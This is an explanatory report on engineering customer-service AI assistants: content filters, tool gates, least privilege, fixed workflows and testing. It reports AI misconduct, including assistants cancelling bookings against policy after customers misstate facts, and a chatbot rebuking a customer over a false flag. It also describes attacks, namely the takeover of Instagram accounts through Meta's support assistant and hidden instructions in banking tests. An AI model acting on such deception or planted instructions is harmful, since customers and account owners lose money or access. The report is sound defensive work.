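The figures of 95% and 1% are optimistic compared with the results of a recent filter for harmful content. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared several filters, each set to flag no more than 5% of safe messages. The paper's own filter caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful replies, and the next best caught about 66% of each. If 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful, a filter that caught 78.6% of them and wrongly flagged the full 5% of safe ones would produce about 79 correct flags and 4,995 wrong ones. Off-topic content may be easier or harder to recognise than harmful content, so an operator can't assume that a scope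 filter would have the same rates.

In the same comparison, a filter built on a DeepSeek model almost matched Iris's F1 score on harmful requests, with 88.5% against 88.8%. Under the 5% limit, however, it caught only 46.6% of them, against 78.6% for Iris. An operator should therefore compare filters at the rate of wrong flags it can tolerate rather than choose one by its F1 score.

### What to do with a flagged message

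In January 2025 a customer of the British bank Virgin Money asked its chatbot whether he could merge two savings accounts. His question included the bank's name, and the chatbot told him not to use words like that and threatened to end the chat, according to *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’* (Hogg, 2025). The bank said the cause was more complicated than a single banned word, and it withdrew the chatbot, an older model already due for improvement. The mistaken flag became news because the chatbot rebuked the customer instead of politely asking him to rephrase, which would have been a small nuisance.

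In the example above, ending the chat after every flag would shut out up to 999 customers with proper requests. Handing these chats to employees would serve customers better but is expensive. At five minutes each, the 1,094 flagged messages would take about 91 hours of staff time, most of it spent on false alarms.

A redirection loses far fewer customers. The program can reply, "I can help with orders, deliveries and refunds. Which of these is your question about?" A customer with a proper request can answer in a few words, and someone who wanted Python code still doesn't get it. If one in five of the wrongly flagged customers gave up, the operator would lose about 200 of them rather than 999. The redirection should be fixed text sent by ordinary code, because a model that writes its own may also answer the off-topic question.

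The operator can also have a slower, more careful model recheck the flagged messages before the program responds, which adds 1,094 checks rather than 100,000. If the second model confirmed 90% of the correct flags and cleared 90% of the wrong ones, about 86 correct and 100 wrong flags would remain. The gain would be smaller if both models misclassified the same messages.

The response should also depend on how much harm an undetected off-topic reply could do. CX Foundation regards such replies as a minor embarrassment unless they touch pricing, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. A restaurant assistant that occasionally writes a few lines of code can therefore manage with a lenient filter and a redirection. Medical advice like that from Glean's chatbot justifies a stricter filter, even if it wrongly flags more messages, provided that customers are referred to someone qualified to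 help.

A customer can get stuck if the filter flags a legitimate request and redirects the conversation each time the customer rewords it. The program should count the flags in each conversation and offer to transfer the customer to an employee after the second flag. Beauchamp started asking DPD's chatbot for poems only after he had failed to reach an employee.

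## Actions the assistant should not have taken

An assistant with tools can cancel a booking, pay out money or give a stranger access to an account. An operator can correct an invented policy or an off-topic poem by sending another message, but a message does not reverse these actions.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant to cancel a flight. The model calls the cancellation tool, the booking system marks the booking as cancelled and reports success, and the model tells the customer.

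If the airline's policy forbids cancelling that type of ticket, the outcome depends on what the tool checks. Some tools check only that the request is well-formed and that the booking exists. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls such tools policy-permissive. With these tools, the airline's rule exists only as text in the system prompt, and if the model fails to apply it, the tool cancels the booking. No error appears, the trace shows a normal conversation, and the only sign of the mistake is a wrong entry in the database. A tool that checked the ticket type would return an error, which the model could explain to the customer.

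### The Instagram account takeovers

In March 2026 Meta launched its AI support assistant worldwide and advertised that it could act for users, for example by resetting passwords (Meta, 2026). Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) had already credited AI with making account recovery faster and simpler.

Attackers used Meta's assistant to attach their own email addresses to other people's Instagram accounts and take them over. Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and lists 20,225 people affected. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force on the last weekend of May. Meta switched the tool off on 31 May and cancelled the unused reset links.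 It informed state authorities on 5 June and users a week later, in its *Notice of security incident* (2026).

The start date is uncertain. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People's Instagram*, cites a 404 Media report, based on messages in Telegram groups, that the flaw had existed for several months. Meta's dates cover only about six weeks.

The number of victims is also uncertain. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI*, writes that Meta notified "at least" 20,225 people. But Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes its count of 37 users in that state as an upper bound, because some owners may have used the tool to recover their own accounts. The same presumably applies to the total. The count excludes accounts with two-factor authentication,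 which requires a second proof of identity at login. Outsiders could reset the passwords of these accounts but not log in.

Meta told Nebraska that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code. The system should have compared the requester's email address with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed. Instead, it sent a password reset link to the address the requester supplied.

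Press reports mostly describe hackers tricking a chatbot. Ian Goldin, a security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares the attack to talking an employee into giving access. Meta instead attributes it to a bug that left a check missing. The two explanations call for different repairs, since making the model harder to manipulate might prevent the trick but would not restore the check. Meta's explanation is convenient for its AI product, and the company has not said how the bug arose. But it does identify the most important safeguard, which was to require proof that the requester owned the account before sending anything to a new address. Ordinary code should have enforced this regardless of the model's output.

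Meta promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool, and has told users that it fixed the bug. A strict comparison of addresses also turns away owners who have lost access to their old email account. They need another way to prove who they are, or an employee who can help them.

### Fewer and narrower tools

Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, advises operators not to connect a support bot in a way that allows "one-shot account takeovers". His advice applies least privilege, an old computer security principle, which for an assistant means providing only the tools its job requires. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries needs a tool to look up orders, but not one that changes email addresses.

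An operator can also restrict a tool that the assistant does need. If the model gives a password-reset tool both an account name and an email address, a customer's false statement or the model's own mistake can send the reset link to the wrong person. If the tool instead takes only the account name and looks up the address in the account record, the model cannot supply a different one. Similarly, the operator can limit a refund tool to the card used to pay for the order.

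Least privilege doesn't help when an action is right for some customers and wrong for others. An airline's assistant may need to cancel bookings, but only those that the policy allows. A tool gate, which is ordinary code that checks a rule before a tool call runs, can enforce that limit.

### Four gates for a simulated airline

Reddy and colleagues tested tool gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the assistant gets a written policy, tools that only read records and tools that change them, and it passes a task if the final database is correct and its replies meet any stated requirements. *PolicyGuard* (2026) classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as requests the assistant must refuse and 26 as requests it must carry out.

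Reddy and colleagues ran each task five times, first without gates and then with them, using OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini as the assistant and another model as the customer. In 78% of the failures without gates, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error. That figure probably includes changes the assistant should have made but didn't, so it isn't the share of failures caused by forbidden actions.

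The gates were short pieces of code. Each one looked at the proposed call and the current database, then either let the call run or rejected it with a reason. The model could read the reason and try something else. Four gates made up the main version:

| Gate | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible under the policy |
| Read first | Changing a record that the assistant has not looked up |
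| Baggage | Charging the wrong price for bags, or removing bags against the policy |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers on a booking |

The share of successful runs rose by 10 to 12 percentage points:

| Assistant | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
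| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The assistant also became more consistent. GPT-4o mini solved 8% of the tasks in all five attempts without gates and 26% with them. The result for GPT-5.2 is less certain, because the researchers did not repeat it and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Both models are now well behind the best available.

Most failures remained even with the gates, which reduced failures in the first 250 runs from 176 to 145. The success rate is also hard to interpret because so many tasks call for a refusal. An assistant that politely refused everything could pass up to 48% of the tasks, more than GPT-4o mini passed with gates.

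The gates worked best against false statements. In one task, the customer misstates the facts to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The assistant handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. The cancellation gate read the booking's details from the database, so the customer's claims did not affect the result.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports similar results from a separate experiment with a gate built from the same airline policy. The gate raised a large model's success rate from 39% to 54% but made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. An operator can therefore estimate a gate's benefit in advance by counting how often its assistant attempts forbidden changes.

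### Legitimate requests that the gates refused

Reddy and colleagues compared the rejected calls with the correct solution to each task. A rejection was wrong if the correct solution included the blocked change.

| Gate | Rejections | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 0 |
| Read first | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage | 42 | 40 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 0 |

Of the 302 rejections, 60 were wrong, or one in five. The baggage gate made 40 of the wrong rejections and only two correct ones. Without it, the share of wrong rejections would be about 8%. The effect on the customer also depends on the gate. After a wrong rejection by the read-first gate, the assistant can look up the record and try again, but if the baggage gate's rule is wrong, a second attempt will also fail.

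The researchers don't report how many legitimate changes the assistant attempted, so the share of legitimate requests that the gates refused is unknown.

They also tested a set of five gates, including one left out of the main version, by removing one gate at a time. Success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate. It rose slightly when they removed any other gate, even the passenger-count gate, which had made no mistakes. Some of these differences are probably chance, but there is little sign that any gate except the cancellation gate improved the overall result.

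Even a correct rejection can leave a customer without help. In one task, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which never found a permitted solution and failed all five attempts. As with flagged messages, the program can hand the conversation to an employee after the second rejection.

Gates are also not worth adding where the tools already enforce the rules. Many tools did so in eight of the benchmark's retail tasks, where successful runs fell from 40 of 64 without gates to 37 with them. The researchers attribute most of this small drop to a coding error that made one gate block corrected requests the tool would have accepted.

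### Letting a model draft the gates

A large operator may have hundreds of rules, and writing a gate for each takes time. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn a written policy into rules, which ordinary code then checked and enforced. On the airline tasks, the assistant without a gate made 353 changes to records, 234 (66.3%) of which broke at least one of the researchers' encoded reference rules. With the gate, it made 116 changes, three (2.6%) of which broke one. Permitted changes fell only from 119 to 113, so the gate seems to have prevented mainly forbidden ones.

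The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the rule that customers must confirm changes. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the figure is 36.8%. In the retail tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, so the retail tools evidently don't enforce every policy rule.

The model's draft rules were not safe to use directly. The model turned the instruction to authenticate the customer before any action into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two the assistant needed for authentication, so no conversation could have got past authentication. The automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop.

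Some faulty rules look correct when read, so Yu and colleagues ran the finished rules over recorded conversations from an assistant without a gate. One rule from the development stage would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in conversations that had ended successfully. Before turning on a gate, an operator with stored traces can run the same check to estimate how many legitimate requests the gate would refuse.

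Yu and colleagues also tested a gate on simulated banking tasks in which attackers hide instructions in material that the assistant reads. Without the gate, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded, and with it none did. When there was no attack, success on the user's own tasks fell from 79.2% without the gate to 70.8% with it. The drop could be chance, since there were only 16 tasks, but one clear cause was that the gate allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. It therefore refused a legitimate request to pay a bill when the account number appeared only in the bill.

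### Rules that depend on hidden facts

The assistants in the airline tests could look up the facts they needed, such as the type of ticket. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies what happens when they can't. Its test, PhantomPolicy, simulates an office assistant that sends emails and shares files. In one case, an employee asks it to share a folder of welcome documents with a colleague. One file, called "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see, but this restriction doesn't appear in anything the assistant can read.

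The test has 60 risky cases like this and 60 similar but safe ones. Wu and Gong ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on all 120 and had people review every result. Each model broke the rules in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The system prompt included instructions to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably made the results worse. Still, a model can't reliably obey a rule if it can't see the facts the rule depends on.

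Wu and Gong compared three remedies. The table shows how many violations each left in about 600 runs, including a few on the safe cases:

| Remedy | Violations left | Safe runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 304 | None |
| General rules in the system prompt | 139 | Not reported |
| Filter on visible content | 182 | 5 |
| Check with access to the hidden facts | 37 | 5 |

**General rules in the system prompt** more than halved the violations, but the effect varied greatly by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the rules in 15 of the 60 risky cases, and GPT-5.4 nano in 51. The models still couldn't see which files were confidential, so they presumably improved by being more cautious. More cautious models may also refuse proper requests. Wu and Gong count rule violations in the safe cases but not refusals, so it is unknown whether the rules had this effect.

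The **content filter** searched outgoing text and files for signs such as dollar amounts and the word "salary". It rarely blocked a safe action but caught only 40% of the violations, because most of the confidential material contained none of these signs. Wu and Gong deliberately kept this filter simple, and a commercial product would probably do better.

Wu and Gong's system, Sentinel, looks up who may see each document and whether each recipient is still active. Before an action runs, it works out what the action would change and checks the result against a set of rules. It caught 88% of the violations and wrongly blocked five safe actions. That count may understate how often it interferes with safe actions, because Sentinel can also pause an action to ask the user. Wu and Gong give conflicting accounts of whether they counted such pauses on safe actions as errors.

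Sentinel also had ideal conditions, since Wu and Gong wrote both the cases and the rules and supplied every fact it needed. In another experiment, they randomly deleted people and documents from its database. Sentinel caught all the violations when the database was complete, 87% on average when a tenth of the entries were missing, and 52% when half were. A company with incomplete records should expect weaker protection.

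In customer service too, the record that the assistant sees may omit important facts, such as a warning that an order is under investigation for fraud. A refund gate should then read the warning directly from the fraud team's system.

### A refund gate, step by step

Consider a hypothetical shop that gives refunds within 30 days of delivery. Its assistant has a refund tool with two inputs, an order number and an amount. The gate could look like this:

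```
when the model requests refund(order_number, amount):
    order = look up order_number in the order database
    if the order or any fact needed below is missing:   refuse
    if order.customer is not the logged-in customer:    refuse
    if today - order.delivery_date > 30 days:           refuse
    if amount <= 0:                                     refuse
    if order.refunded_so_far + amount > order.price:    refuse
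    otherwise:                                          run the refund
```

On 20 June, Maya logs in and asks for refunds on two orders, an $80 lamp that arrived on 8 June and a $120 chair. She writes that the chair came last week, and the model treats this as true, but the order database shows that the chair arrived on 1 May.

| Check | Lamp, $80 | Chair, $120 |
|---|---|---|
| The order and its details exist | Yes | Yes |
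| It belongs to Maya | Yes | Yes |
| It arrived within the last 30 days | Yes (12 days) | No (50 days) |
| The amount is above zero | Yes | Not reached |
| Total refunds stay within the price | Yes ($80 of $80) | Not reached |
| **Result** | Refund runs | Refused |

If the model requests the lamp refund again an hour later, the last check stops it, because $80 + $80 is more than $80. The program has to lock the order between the check and the payment, or two requests that arrive at the same moment could both pass.

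The gate uses only facts from the login or the database, not from the conversation. This is especially important for the customer's identity. If the gate accepted a name typed into the chat, anyone could claim a refund on someone else's order, much as outsiders claimed other people's Instagram accounts.

The gate also blocks a call if it can't find a fact it needs. Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, let a call run if the gate itself crashed, so that faulty gates would not block legitimate changes. That is reasonable in a simulation, but for payments and account access a refusal followed by a handoff is safer.

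If the delivery date in the database is wrong and the chair did come last week, the gate will block a legitimate refund. The gate should therefore return a reason that the assistant can pass on, and Maya should have a way to reach an employee who can correct the record.

### Rules that don't fit in a gate

Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that code can decide from the current records and the details of the request. They exclude rules that require legal interpretation or human judgement. Many ordinary customer-service rules fall outside this limit for one reason or another:

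| Rule | Why a gate can't enforce it | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refund goods that arrived damaged | The database doesn't record their condition | Have an employee look at a photo |
| Make exceptions in cases of hardship | It takes judgement | Hand the conversation to an employee |
| Change a booking only if the customer agrees | Agreement in free text can be ambiguous | Require a click on a button |
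| Offer a new flight after a cancellation | A gate can stop an action but can't start one | Have ordinary code send the offer |
| Never promise a delivery date | The promise is in the reply, not in a tool call | Check the reply |

An operator can sometimes turn a vague rule into one that code can check, as with the button. The gate can read the record of a click, so no one has to interpret a message to decide whether the customer agrees.

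When a rule depends on what the customer means, a second model can read the conversation and approve or block each change, as in *PolicyGuard*. This covers more rules than code can, but it is slower. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt the method, it added 74% to the average length of a simulated conversation. The second model can also be wrong. In another test, by Zhang and colleagues, an assistant had to recognise from ordinary text when a task was due. Enforcing a model's judgement on this made their smaller assistant less successful than it had been with no help. Where such a mistake would be serious, the second model can send doubtful requests to an employee for approval.

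## Instructions and fixed workflows

An operator that wants its assistant to check a customer's identity before discussing an order can write "always verify the customer first" in the system prompt, or it can have ordinary code run the check and call the model only after the customer has passed. The instruction takes a minute to write and needs no programmer. The code takes longer, but the model can't skip the check. Every operator has to decide how much to leave to instructions and how much to enforce in software. A tool gate enforces a rule about a single action, while a fixed workflow enforces the order of steps in a conversation.

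### What a line in the system prompt does

An instruction such as "never promise a delivery date" makes the assistant less likely to give a date, but doesn't rule it out. A customer who keeps asking for a date can make it more likely again.

Salesforce's *Doomprompting Won't Get You Predictable AI Agents* describes companies that keep adding lines with "always" and "only" to their prompts. It says models follow such lines 95% of the time and calls a 5% failure rate a dealbreaker for tasks like order returns. Salesforce, which sells the assistant-building platform Agentforce, gives no data for the 95% and is promoting a scripting language as the alternative. But failures do add up across a procedure. If a return has five required steps and the model follows each instruction 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 77% of returns (0.95⁵) will include every step.

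An instruction also covers only the failures someone has thought of, as with Lindy's ban on Rickrolls, and a broader instruction can cause new failures. In *The "Intern" in the Machine*, Salesforce says its own service assistant recommended competitors' software to customers. The company told the assistant never to mention another company's product, but then it couldn't help customers connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. Salesforce replaced the ban with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. The new instruction covers more situations, but the model has to judge how to apply it in each one.

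### More rules, less compliance

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules concerned structure, such as the number of words and the exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. A program checked the results. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule, out of 160 essays for each figure:

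| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

A longer list gives the model more chances to fail, but this explains only part of the drop. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 10, about 77% of its essays (0.938⁴) would have been flawless rather than 24%. Conflicts between rules may be another cause. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that tension between instructions grows with their number and is an important factor in the decline.

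Eliav's essays are a harsher test than most support chats, because every rule applied to every essay. In a support prompt, the rules on refunds don't matter to a customer asking about opening hours. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews tests that come closer to real use:

- AgentIF uses instructions from real applications, including long system prompts. The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them.
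- AdvancedIF uses dialogues written by experts. GPT-5, the best model tested, met every requirement in 77.9% of them on average.
- SEQUOR tests whether models keep to an instruction over 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one instruction and by more than 38% with several.

The AgentIF and AdvancedIF figures come from strict grading, in which one missed requirement fails the whole reply, and better models have appeared since. However, lenient grading can hide missed instructions. Kutomanov cites a 2025 study by Harada and colleagues in which 66% of replies passed on all ten instructions when a model judged them, but only 21% when a program checked them. Operators should therefore use code to check any rule that code can check.

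Reformatting the prompt is unlikely to help much. Eliav found no format that worked best for every model, although Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with 40 or more rules written as prose or a table. Removing outdated or contradictory rules is a better use of time.

### When the customer asks for the opposite

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 requests that conflicted with a rule in the system prompt. The models followed the rule 84.6% of the time on average, and the best, GPT 5.4, followed it in 98.3% of cases. Each test had only one user message, so the benchmark didn't measure what happens when a customer persists.

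The models stayed within permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but followed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time. An operator can enforce that ban by not giving the model any tools.

Firmer wording helped considerably. When users directly asked for something forbidden, average compliance with the rule was 78.3% when the prompt stated it plainly and 93.2% when the prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. About one such request in fifteen still succeeded against the firmer wording.

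Some models give the operator's instructions little priority over the user's. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models on conflicts over formatting, wording and style. Some usually followed the system prompt, others usually followed the user, and for others the source of the instruction made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, followed the system prompt in only 13% of cases in one experiment. An operator's existing prompt may therefore not work as before after a switch to a cheaper model. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review, also cites evidence that reordering instructions can make replies less stable.

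### Lindy's move to set steps

Flo Crivello told Latent Space that the first version of Lindy's product was essentially one giant prompt and a collection of tools. A customer who wanted an assistant to answer support tickets typed an instruction to check the company's knowledge base and then reply. The model could choose to skip the search.

Lindy rebuilt the product in 2024. Customers now put together a sequence of steps on the screen:

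1. A support ticket arrives.
2. The program searches the knowledge base.
3. The model writes a reply with the search results in front of it.

The second step always runs because the model does not control whether it runs. Models still handle language tasks within individual steps. In one of Crivello's workflows, a model picks out the date, price and number of guests from a booking email, and the program adds them to a spreadsheet. Crivello's principle is to use "as much AI as necessary and as little as possible".

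Another reason was that, by his estimate, 60% or 70% of the prompts people typed were too vague for even a human to understand. Choosing steps from a menu makes people say what they want.

Crivello says that the assistants became far more reliable, but gives no figures. A compulsory search for Lindy's non-existent video tutorials would have found nothing, and the model could still have made up a link. The workflow therefore also needs a branch for empty results.

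### The "Beyond IVR" benchmark

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs directly. IVR, or interactive voice response, is the technology behind telephone menus. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which runs assistants for call centres. They built a benchmark called JourneyBench from three business procedures, for loan applications, online orders and telecoms support. A language model drafted ten procedures, and five call-centre employees reviewed them. The researchers used three of the four that all five reviewers approved.

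Each procedure is a flowchart. For a loan, the assistant has to verify the applicant's identity, evaluate the credit score, assess finances and risk, and only then reach a decision. Each task has its own tools and conditions for what happens next. For example, the procedure continues to one task if the risk tool returns "acceptable" and to another if it returns "high".

JourneyBench compares the assistant's tool calls with the correct sequence. This catches errors that a test of whether customers got what they wanted would miss, such as giving a customer a loan without doing the risk assessment. A conversation scores 0 if any call is missing, extra or out of order. Otherwise, the score is the share of details, such as customer numbers, that the assistant entered correctly.

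The all-at-once agent had the whole procedure in its system prompt, written as if-then rules, along with every tool. The step-by-step agent had only the current task and its tools. After each tool call, ordinary code checked the result against the flowchart and swapped in the next task. GPT-4o played the customer in 703 test conversations. In some, everything worked, in others a tool returned an error, and in the rest the customer lacked required information.

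| Model | Instructions | Everything works | A tool fails | Information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All at once | 0.871 | 0.511 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4o mini | All at once | 0.720 | 0.326 | 0.263 |
| GPT-4o mini | Step by step | 0.718 | 0.816 | 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | All at once | 0.234 | 0.285 | 0.240 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step by step | 0.504 | 0.776 | 0.453 |
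| Llama 3.3 | All at once | 0.237 | 0.264 | 0.256 |
| Llama 3.3 | Step by step | 0.311 | 0.345 | 0.332 |

The design improved the two OpenAI models' scores only in conversations where something went wrong, and made almost no difference when everything worked. Scores can be higher for tool failures than for normal conversations because the correct sequence ends early, so the assistant mainly has to stop.

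Balaji and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4o mini with step-by-step instructions scored higher on average (0.649) than GPT-4o given all the instructions at once (0.564). This result also depends on the disrupted conversations, since GPT-4o was well ahead when everything worked. They report GPT-4o's step-by-step average as 0.717, but its three scores in the table average 0.753. The reported averages match the scores in every other row, so one of GPT-4o's figures is probably wrong. With either average, GPT-4o did better with step-by-step instructions than with all of them at once.

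When a telecoms customer didn't have his customer number, the all-at-once agent replied "No problem at all!" and offered to move on to outages or upgrades, although the procedure required verification first. The step-by-step agent said it could not continue without the number.

In the second, the verification tool failed, and the customer asked whether there was an outage in the Downtown area. The all-at-once agent said there was. The step-by-step agent replied that it had no tool to check, which was true at that point in the flowchart. JourneyBench counts the first answer as a violation, but many companies would tell anyone about an outage in their area. The step-by-step agent's restriction may have served no purpose, and it left the customer without a useful answer.

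Fixed steps also didn't prevent mistakes within a step. Both designs sometimes entered a sample value from a tool's description instead of the customer's own, such as a credit score of 700 instead of 720. Some low test scores were due to the simulated customer, which occasionally made up information or ended the conversation too soon.

All four models date from 2024. Observe.AI uses the step-by-step design for more than 6,000 calls a day, so it is practical, but the researchers don't compare it with the other design on real calls.

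### A newer model with the whole procedure

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. One version had the entire flowchart in its prompt. In the other, LangGraph, a popular framework for building assistants, supplied the instructions one step at a time. The researchers simulated 200 conversations per version for each of three procedures. A conversation failed if a judge model gave it 3 or less out of 5 for completing the procedure:

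| Procedure | Steps in flowchart | Failures, whole procedure in prompt | Failures, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 11.5% | 24.0% |
| Zoom technical support | 14 | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 5.0% | 17.0% |

The judge was also a Claude model, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 score all the conversations again. GPT-4.1 also rated the whole-procedure version higher for completing the procedure, accuracy and consistency. That version cost 30% to 40% more because the program sent the flowchart again with every call, but even for insurance claims it cost only 22 cents per conversation, compared with 17 cents for the other version.

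The most important difference from *Beyond IVR* is how the next step was chosen. Balaji and colleagues used ordinary code to read a tool's result and pick the branch. In the LangGraph version, a model picked the branch based on the conversation so far, and a wrong choice could send the customer through the wrong part of the procedure. Dennis and colleagues' work is therefore evidence against having a model choose each branch separately, but not against branches that code can decide.

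Their procedures also used no tools, so the tests did not cover tool failures, where fixed steps helped GPT-4o most. They accept that workflows with tools, and smaller models, may still benefit from outside control. One of their examples is also unconvincing. They blame the step-by-step version for losing the fact that a €2,600 travel budget was per person, but the simulated customer said so only after the misunderstanding.

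Both studies found that a capable model can follow a procedure in its prompt when nothing goes wrong. Neither tested a current model with tools that fail.

### Scripts at Salesforce and Intercom

Salesforce moved towards fixed steps in 2025. According to the company's guide for software architects, the model in the earlier version of Agentforce made every decision as it went, with no guaranteed path through a workflow. Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (October 2025) reported on Agent Script, a language in which operators can write conditions and required actions. A Salesforce executive told Tech Brew that some companies' assistants talked sensibly but didn't verify users or follow business processes.

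That December, The Information reported that Salesforce's trust in language models had declined. According to Wallstreetcn's *"Illusions" affect "reliability"!* (2025), which summarises the report, the home-security company Vivint had told its Agentforce assistant to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation. The assistant sometimes didn't, for no apparent reason. Vivint and Salesforce solved the problem by adding a trigger in ordinary software that always sends the survey.

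According to the same summary, Agentforce's technology chief said that models start to omit instructions when given more than eight. Eliav's results suggest that this is not a general limit, since Claude Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules in 94% of essays.

Salesforce denies that it has lost trust in the models. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Madhav Thattai, an executive in the company's AI business, told Morgan that models still handle conversation and reasoning, but that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare. Salesforce also expects to loosen the scripts over time, as a manager gives an intern more freedom.

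In October 2025 Intercom began testing a feature for its assistant, Fin, that lets operators describe a process in ordinary language and add if-else conditions or code where they need certainty. Fin can still adjust when a customer interrupts or changes their mind, according to *Fin Procedures* (2025). Intercom's *Announcing major updates to Procedures and Simulations* lists improvements to both the fixed controls and Fin's ability to adapt. Both companies sell the mixed design they recommend, and neither supports the recommendation with failure rates for the alternatives.

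### Choosing which steps to fix

Fixed steps are most useful where skipping one would do real harm and code can check whether it was done. Identity checks, searches and compulsory notices usually meet both conditions. Fixed steps also make decisions easier to audit. If a customer complains about a refused loan, an employee can see from the trace which tool result sent the application down which branch. With a freer agent, the employee can see what the agent did but may have to guess why.

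The main drawback of fixed workflows is upkeep. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their design depends on a precise model of the business, which is hard to produce where procedures change often or nobody has written them down. When a policy changes, someone has to find and edit every affected branch. Changing a line in a prompt is quicker, but the new line can affect replies on other subjects, so the operator has more to retest.

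Fixed steps can also limit the benefit of a better model. In *Beyond IVR*, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o raised the average score by 0.13 when the model received all its instructions at once, but by only 0.07 to 0.10 when it received them step by step, depending on which of GPT-4o's conflicting averages is right. Llama 3.3 did poorly with either design, so fixed steps don't make up for every weakness in a model.

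*PolicyGuide* proposes a middle option between instructions and fixed workflows. The assistant runs the conversation freely while a separate checker tracks the required steps and reports any that remain to the assistant. Customers can then raise things in any order, and the operator can use the same workflow with a different assistant.

The operator has to plan for requests that fit no branch, whichever design it chooses. For example, a customer who wants to return a gift bought by someone who has since died may not have the order number required in the first step. The program can let the model answer general questions outside the workflow, without access to tools that change records, and hand everything else to an employee.

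## Testing, monitoring and repair after release

Before release, an operator might test its assistant on a few hundred or a few thousand questions. That many questions is enough to find common failures, but one as rare as Lindy's Rickroll will almost certainly not appear until customers are using the assistant.

### Why tests before release miss rare failures

Suppose a failure occurs with probability p in each reply. A single reply is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n independent replies are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, that second probability has to fall to 5%:

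(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The number of replies needed is therefore about 3/p, or about three million for a failure that occurs once in a million replies.

| Failure rate | Replies needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that a test of 1,000 replies shows it |
|---|---|---|
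| 1 in 100 | 300 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.1% |

Someone also has to recognise the failure. If reviewers notice only half of the cases they read, the numbers in the middle column double.

The formula assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what customers ask. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general version in which each question has its own probability of failure:

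chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

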